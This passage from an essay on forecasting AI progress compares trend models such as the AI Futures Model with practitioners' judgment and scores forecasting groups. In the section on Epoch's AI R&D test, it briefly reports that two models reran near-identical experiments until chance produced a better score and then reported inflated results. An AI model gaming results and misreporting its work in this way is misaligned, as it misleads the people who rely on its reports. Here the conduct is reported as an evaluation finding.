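It is harder to assume the same optimism bias in AI practitioners. The sales managers leaned towards the outcome their companies wanted, but AI practitioners don't all want the same outcome. Discounting every prediction of faster progress would also have done badly in recent years, when most people underestimated AI progress.

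### Incentives, selection and secrecy

Sales forecasters know that their employers influence them. In a study by Robert Fildes of product managers at a multinational company, 92% thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

Staff at AI companies are mostly under pressure to predict fast progress. Many hold shares, whose value depends on what investors expect of AI. People who expect AI to stall also have less reason to join a frontier laboratory or stay there. So when a hundred employees agree that progress will be fast, that is weaker evidence than the same agreement among a hundred people who have no financial stake in AI and were not selected in this way.

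Researchers who work on unsolved problems have a different bias. Their reputations may depend on a problem being hard, but even a researcher with no such stake sees a skewed sample, because researchers drop problems once AI solves them and move on to ones it can't. If AI solves seven of the ten problems on a researcher's list in a year, and the researcher replaces them with harder ones it can't solve, the models still fail at everything on the list. The researcher's daily work has hardly changed, although AI has improved a lot.

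The people who know most about the next model usually can't talk about it, so public discussion comes from people with older information and from statements that companies chose to release. Outsiders can't conclude from insiders' silence that there is nothing to report. An insider who can't reveal a fact may still be able to give a probability. A forecaster can give that probability some weight if the insider has a record of such forecasts, or if an outside evaluator with access to the model has independently reached a similar view.

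The forecaster can partly correct for incentives by giving more weight to claims that go against the speaker's interest. An AI lab employee who says the next model is disappointing deserves more attention than one who says it is astonishing. Likewise, a researcher who has spent twenty years on a problem and thinks AI will solve it next year is more persuasive than one who thinks AI won't solve it for decades.

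### Does any of this apply to AI progress?

The main objection to this use of the research is that the formulas outperformed experts in settings very unlike AI. Psychologists had hundreds of students or patients, and next year's students resembled last year's. AI progress has happened once, the measurements cover a few years, and the methods keep changing. Kahneman and Klein themselves say a formula needs, among other things, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make it obsolete. A trend line for AI doesn't clearly meet either condition.

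But the same instability also weakens the practitioner's judgment. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that nobody can develop reliable intuitions in an environment without regular patterns. A researcher's judgment also comes from past experience, so if the past is no guide for a model, it is hard to see how it could guide the researcher. Dawes pointed out that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, in reply to a similar objection that experts might do better on long-range outcomes. Formulas start ahead, so experts would overtake them only if the formulas' accuracy fell faster, and Dawes knew of no evidence that it does.

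Dawes's answer is less convincing for AI than it was for student grades. A trend can break suddenly, making every forecast that relies on it wrong at once. Dawes and colleagues reply that people can update models. A forecaster can re-estimate the doubling time whenever a new system appears, whereas few practitioners keep a record of what they used to think. But forecasters can update only after the trend breaks, and someone inside a laboratory may see the break months earlier. The forecaster should listen to that person because, as in the broken-leg case, they have evidence the forecast leaves out.

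The shortage of past cases also affects which kind of model to use. Dawes notes that a formula with carefully estimated weights needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before it reliably beats equal weights. A forecaster with only a few years of data has good reason to prefer a simple trend to an elaborate simulation, and to give a wide range around its forecast. A practitioner's sense that an obstacle will last ten years doesn't become more reliable because data are scarce.

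## Testing the forecaster's own model

Nobody can yet check a model of AI in 2030 against actual outcomes, as psychologists did with their formulas. A forecaster who wants to override a practitioner needs other evidence that the model is reliable enough to justify doing so.

### From a straight line to a simulation

The simplest model is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. METR's time horizons lie roughly on such a line because they double at a fairly steady rate. To get a date from the line, the forecaster also has to choose a target, the horizon at which AI could do the job in question:

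months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

If AI's time horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach one working year (about 2,000 hours) in about 30 months and ten working years 13 months after that. The forecaster fits the trend to data but has to guess which horizon to use as the target.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with this line and lets it bend. The line bends down if computing power and staff grow more slowly than they have, and up as AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. It may also bend up because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The model runs many simulations with different inputs, and the spread of the results is the forecast.

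The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers. The simulated AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary too. The project says that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

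A forecast can depend more on the model's design than on the data. The version of the model behind *AI 2027* predicted superhuman coding in 2027 or 2028 with typical inputs, while the December 2025 version predicted 2032. The difference came mostly from a new way of modelling how AI speeds up research, which changed the team's views more than the new evidence since April 2025 had.

### A practitioner's number inside the model

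Forecasters often take some of their inputs from practitioners. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements, but Kokotajlo also cut the target horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that cut alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

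By August 2026 the team was less happy with time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* therefore added a forecast that extrapolates coding uplift. It models growth in uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means no gain from AI. Moving from 1.5x to 2x thus doubles the gain, from 0.5 to 1.

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

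Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20x. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The doubling time came largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. The gain over 1x grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the subject of the later survey, was ahead of the long-term trend in capabilities. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

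Kokotajlo treated the level of uplift more sceptically. The staff's 4x became 2x after Kokotajlo weighed it against Greenblatt's newer estimate of 1.7x and a METR experiment that found 1.04x to 1.2x. (METR thinks its experiment understates the gain, because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part.)

A forecaster can distrust the size of the gains that staff report and still use the trend. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time comes out the same. The trend misleads only if the exaggeration grows or the surveys aren't comparable. These two surveys may not be comparable, because the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean.

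Changing the inputs to the same formula shows how much each one matters. Every row uses a final uplift of 20x and counts from August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (staff's level) | 3.5 months (staff's corrected trend) | 9 | May 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | 21 | May 2028 |
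| 1.2x (top of METR's range) | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |

A forecaster can therefore override only part of the practitioners' judgment. Rejecting the staff's level but accepting their trend gives November 2027, and rejecting both gives a later date. An engineer who says "AI makes me only 1.2 times as fast" disputes one input, and accepting that figure moves Kokotajlo's date by a year. An engineer who says "no company will prefer AI to its programmers before 2040" must be disputing something else, probably the assumption that the gain keeps doubling.

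The final uplift matters less. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the typical case, and using that figure adds less than four months to the forecast. This is an advantage over forecasting with time horizons, where choosing a horizon of ten working years instead of one adds more than a year.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo found that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person guessed the inputs for all three methods. The team concedes that it might have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed its views, although it tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs.

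Members of the team also got very different answers from the same program. After each had chosen inputs and adjusted for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles were June 2027 and October 2070. A practitioner who expects the Automated Coder in 2031 disagrees with Kokotajlo but is well within Lifland's range.

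### The critique of the AI 2027 models

The most detailed outside check of these models was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal. Titotal went through the code behind the scenario's dates and objected to its curves, its use of data and its guesses.

The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. These times never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. When a reader of the scenario changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

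METR had measured only 11 systems, too few to show which curve was right. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted the measurements almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal used six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and got dates for a superhuman coder that ranged from mid-2026 to never.

The forecasters also had a second, more complicated method, which they preferred. It was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. The code never used the curve. It used dates the forecasters had typed in, although Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed those dates.

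The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of the criticism. A bug in the code for how AI speeds up research had made the median date about nine months earlier. After the team dealt with all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, Lifland's median in the time-horizon version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

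The team defended the curve itself, and said it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. One of its reasons was that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. The team also argued that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than it seems, since long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. In the critique, titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

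The team's argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually. But it doesn't establish when the bend begins, or why each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3%, and the forecast dates depend on both.

Lifland and titotal disagree most about whether to use such a model. In titotal's view, a model needs a strong theory or a good fit to data before anyone relies on it, and this one had neither. Lifland replies that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess when AI will be able to do legal work, and the alternative to a flawed model is usually a guess with no model behind it. That argument supports using the model as one input, but it doesn't justify giving a practitioner's judgment no weight. The corrections moved Lifland's median by 27 months, so in 2025 a dispute over a year or two was within the model's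 margin of error.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The AI 2027 scenario contains many predictions that people can now check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The results behind that average varied widely. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's uplift to research was well behind the predicted pace, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the scenario's start. Time horizons kept pace with a typical run of the original model, but grew at two thirds of the pace of a curve that the team had published by mistake.

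By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the improvement came from new data, but the team had also dropped older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Uplift was still far behind the other measures, and its grade matters much more than the average in a dispute about how much AI helps researchers.

*AI 2027* had been too fast so far, but in November the newer model was too slow, by its developers' own estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from a METR assessment of Anthropic that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. If the 1.7x estimate is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of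 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

The authors responded partly by keeping the same model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But only a few runs remained, because METR's estimate was unlikely under the model. If progress sped up for a reason the model leaves out, those are the wrong runs to trust. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the authors all now expect the milestone in 2027. They couldn't reach firm conclusions about why their model had been wrong.

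Karthik Tadepalli thinks they revised too quickly. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) offers extra computing power for experiments as another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. If Anthropic had twice as much as the trend implies, Greenblatt's formula gives 1.24x progress even if AI helps no more than before (2^0.45 is about 1.37, and two thirds of that plus one third is 1.24). A company whose researchers became more productive would also have good reason to give them more computing power. If Tadepalli is right, the model's error was smaller than its authors believe.

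A standard correction can't fix errors like these. A forecaster who responded to the February grading by slowing every forecast by a third would have been further off in November.

### From benchmark scores to real work

Practitioners usually object that high scores don't mean an AI can do the job. Epoch AI tested this twice in the autumn of 2026, once on AI research and once on its own employees' tasks.

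For the research test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The models had to invent a better way to train an AI after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and accounting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help.

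Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then reported inflated results. A research manager would have to check everything they produced, which would offset some of the time saved. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still couldn't match its results, so they also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

The test used a single published method, and published methods are the ones that worked. Many human teams with the same computing time would also have failed to match it. The result is still evidence that a long time horizon on well-defined coding tasks doesn't mean an AI can run a research project.

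The second test covered tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the work by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the two leading models averaged 65%. They say benchmarks overstate what AI can do on the job because designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with old ones, not with people. Companies also sometimes train models to do well on particular benchmarks.

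A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the staff tasks and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. The AI Futures Model uses the same index to measure capability when it extrapolates revenue, so it can assign the same capability to two systems that differ considerably at work.

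These results support the practitioners on where AI is today, but they are weaker evidence about the trend. In February 2026 an Epoch researcher tried to hand over parts of the job to AI, and it failed every task. By October the best models were earning about two thirds of the marks on a wider set of tasks. If AI's performance on real work consistently lags its benchmark performance by a year, the forecaster can keep the trend and add a year to the date. The practitioner's objection is much more damaging if the lag is growing, which a forecaster can find out only by measuring performance on both real work and benchmarks over time.

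Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Benchmarking a 96-hour horizon requires tasks that take skilled people 96 hours and a reliable way to confirm that they do. Uplift is closer to real work than a benchmark score, but measuring it usually relies on people judging their own speed.

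### Tests to pass before overriding anyone

**Does the model beat a simple rule on data its authors hadn't seen?** For a model of time horizons, the simple rule is METR's straight line. Finding that reality is moving at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace doesn't answer this question, because it leaves out what a simple rule would have predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast of "no change" was off by 2.5 points and *AI 2027* by 10.5, although the scenario did well on revenue. When there is no new data yet, a forecaster can run the model backwards. When titotal did this, the original model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI was speeding up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The backward run looked much better after the team fixed the bug.

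The forecaster should check whether its verdict holds when it varies the inputs over the range that informed critics would accept, and then when it tries a different curve. Every row of the uplift table gives a date before 2030, so the forecaster has some grounds for rejecting a practitioner's "not before 2032". Some rows give dates before 2028 and others don't, so the model can't settle a claim of "not before 2028". It also can't settle the 2032 claim if the practitioner has good evidence that the gain will level off, because every row assumes it won't.

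One wrong input can make an otherwise sound model badly wrong. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that earlier models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when they actually improved by 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement.

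The forecaster should check whether anyone has measured the link between what the model forecasts and the claim in dispute. A forecast of time horizons may be good evidence about coding but poor evidence about whether AI can plan a research project. Similarly, as Tadepalli points out, METR's assessment of Anthropic is about automating AI research, so it doesn't show that an AI that excels at research would soon match experts in every other field. If nobody has measured the link, the forecaster should treat it as another uncertain input and ask the practitioner about it.

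**Has the forecaster published earlier forecasts and kept them?** If a forecaster shows only the latest date, readers can't tell a good model from one just adjusted to fit the news. The AI Futures Project does well here. It publishes its code, inputs and grades, and it reported the 4% figure itself. Its grading would be more convincing if it used the same list of predictions in every round.

A model that fails one of these tests can still be useful in an argument, for instance to find out which input a practitioner rejects, but it doesn't justify giving the practitioner's judgment zero weight.

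## How the two groups have scored in tournaments and surveys

A forecaster who wants to override a practitioner also needs a better track record. The fairest comparisons come from different kinds of people answering the same questions. Three of these cover recent AI progress: a tournament from 2022, a survey about 2025 and a panel that has made forecasts since mid-2025. In all three, most errors were underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

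### The 2022 tournament

Over four months in 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The tournament rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the organisers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published scores in September 2025 for the 38 questions that had resolved.

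Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
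| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Domain experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did, but they still forecast badly. On the Olympiad question, the experts' 8.6% earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% earns 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts had expected AI to win gold in 2030. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them.

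Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Domain experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in green technology, domain experts by more. Domain experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas domain experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

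Domain experts may therefore have been closer on AI because they generally expect new technology to advance quickly, rather than because they knew more about AI. The tournament results can't separate these explanations. The difference matters in a dispute, because a general expectation of fast progress would mislead people once progress slowed.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between the groups would have. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which would place it at roughly the 84th percentile. Individual participants did not beat either naive baseline. The median probably did slightly better than "no change", but it didn't beat extrapolating the trend. The median is also wrong when nearly everyone makes the same error, such as expecting the Olympiad gold years too late.

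Participants did at least know more than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

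### A survey of people who follow AI closely

AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and recruited the 421 respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. In Epoch AI's analysis, 73% said they had professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less, so most respondents were junior practitioners. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

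The table shows the median forecasts and the outcomes. The last column is the rise respondents expected divided by the actual rise, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a lower figure means they expected too small a rise.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Expected rise as share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
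| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

All six forecasts were closer to the outcomes than "no change" would have been, a better result than the typical participant achieved in the 2022 tournament. But the near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. AI Digest collected forecasts before and after the news that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the news and about 10% too high after it.

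Some respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because they expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores for fear of more scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend.

Respondents were also well calibrated on benchmarks. More than a third of them gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

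Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast would still have been too low with the correct starting figure. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have raised $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

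Forecasts about AI's wider effects were less accurate, and the errors went in both directions. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas, and AI Digest asked whether the ratings would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. The figure rose from about 0.4% to about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer.

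People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but were no more accurate. The later group scored slightly better, by 0.07 points on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that size would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

A year of benchmark results can't settle much between the two camps, because someone who thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about real work can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades. According to Epoch AI, how well benchmarks reflect real work is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

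### Who sits on the LEAP panel

LEAP's members are more senior. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 12 of the experts have appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

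Over half of LEAP's experts are economists or policy specialists, who may know a lot about AI without building it. Only 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the top laboratories made up 18% of the experts the institute originally planned to invite but 8% of those who answered the first survey. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the laboratory staff's answers extra weight, and the results hardly changed. Still, when LEAP's experts expect slower progress than occurs, that is little evidence of how well people inside the laboratories forecast.

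The institute pays panellists partly by accuracy, using a scoring rule under which people do best on average by stating their true beliefs. Experts typically spend 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and superforecasters spend 90. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his answers "rushed".

### What LEAP's forecasts look like now

AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts for 2026, 2027 and even 2030.

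| Question | Group and date of forecast | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts, mid-2025 | 31% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts, mid-2025 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts, mid-2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
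| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |

Superforecasters gave about the same FrontierMath forecasts as the experts, while the public expected a score of only 50% by 2030. The median expert gave AI a 25% chance of scoring above 93% by the end of 2030, but AI reached 94% more than four years before that. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of the old answers were wrong, the corrections alone would have raised scores. But AI was already ahead of the experts' forecast at the end of 2025, before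 the update.

Two sets of experts also forecast the top FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents, junior people who followed AI closely, forecast 40% and did better than LEAP's more distinguished panel, which answered months later and forecast 31%. AI Digest's respondents saw a starting score about five points higher, because they had OpenAI's own result for o3 while LEAP used Epoch AI's tests, but that doesn't account for the full nine-point difference between the forecasts.

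The median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, no model had solved more than one, although four models together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 thus amounted to about two problems, and each additional solution raises the score by almost seven points.

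The time-horizon forecasts came from the survey that the institute ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published in June. This horizon is shorter than the one quoted earlier, because a system has to complete 80% of the tasks instead of half. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, with a little over eight months of the year left. The experts' 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of:

8.4 months ÷ log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 7 months

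The older trend was a doubling every seven months. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median panellist's forecast for the end of the year was only about 20 minutes higher.

Panellists also expected the trend to slow down later. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the horizon would reach eight hours, the median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Even with a seven-month doubling time, a horizon of 1.5 hours would reach eight hours in about 17 months, in the autumn of 2027. The experts' date therefore depends on a slowdown, which a forecaster can have good reasons to expect.

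Revenue has also exceeded the panel's forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) puts OpenAI's revenue above $40 billion a year and reports that Anthropic's reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, for a combined total of more than $105 billion. It adds that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. A forecast using that base rate would have been much too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

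### How LEAP's panellists changed their minds

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey. It asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture is a 9.

Among panellists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. The outcome that the largest share of superforecasters thought most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the individual respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than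 a point.

Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner, and their median date for AGI is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. In the panel's 2025 surveys, experts had usually been more bullish where the two groups differed. Discounting superforecasters' current forecasts because they underestimated progress in 2022 would therefore correct for an error they have already partly corrected.

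### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but only slightly. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

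Todd chose which forecasts to compare and is also one of the people scored, but the article includes a poor forecast of Todd's own, that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. AI passed that level in 2025. Of the five LEAP forecasts that Todd reviews, three are within the range Todd gave and two were much too slow.

LEAP's results support only part of the ranking. They confirm that experts underestimated the speed of AI progress, but superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same answers on FrontierMath and time horizons. The 2022 tournament gives stronger evidence for putting superforecasters last. The place of company leaders is also less certain, because they choose what to predict and seldom give probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them on the questions the other groups answered.

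The 18 months were also a period of unusually fast progress, so anyone who tended to predict fast progress would have scored well. The pattern is less clear in earlier periods. Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI research, cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

Machine-learning researchers' accuracy also varied between surveys. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* agrees that the 2016 forecasts were acceptable but says those in the next survey, in 2022, were much worse. That year, researchers estimated about five years for several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and for at least one that AI had already reached. The reader suspects that the good results from 2016 were luck.

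Lifland and Kokotajlo don't fit Todd's picture of slow forecasters, since *AI 2027* has overestimated the pace of AI progress overall. But even they underestimated revenue. Their scenario has the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Which group was closer on which questions

| Kind of question | Who was closer |
|---|---|
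| AI test scores about three years ahead | Domain experts were closer than superforecasters, and both were much too slow. |
| AI test scores up to a year ahead | People who follow AI closely were closer than LEAP's experts on the one question that both answered. |
| Time horizons in 2026 | Experts and superforecasters were level, and both look too slow. |
| General pace of AI capabilities since early 2025 | Company leaders and the builders of *AI 2027* were somewhat too fast, and most others were too slow. |
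| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest's respondents, superforecasters and *AI 2027* were all too low. |
| Public concern about AI | "No change" was closer than people who follow AI closely. |
| Green technology | Superforecasters were closer than domain experts, and both expected too much. |

A superforecaster's general record is therefore a poor reason to override a practitioner's forecast of next year's benchmark scores. It is a better reason when the question depends on how fast a technology becomes cheap or widespread, although the evidence for this comes from forecasts about hydrogen and carbon capture, not AI.

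Forecasts about driverless cars will test the two groups on a subject closer to AI. Superforecasters on the panel expect driverless cars to provide 2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, close to Mayland's forecast and well below the experts' 7%. For 2030, superforecasters expect 8% and experts 20%.

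## How earlier disagreements about AI capabilities ended

The people with the most hands-on experience of a problem rarely enter forecasting tournaments, but they give opinions in interviews and at conferences. Some of those opinions include a date or a number, so we can compare them with what happened. We can make at least part of that comparison for four well-known disputes.

### Computer Go

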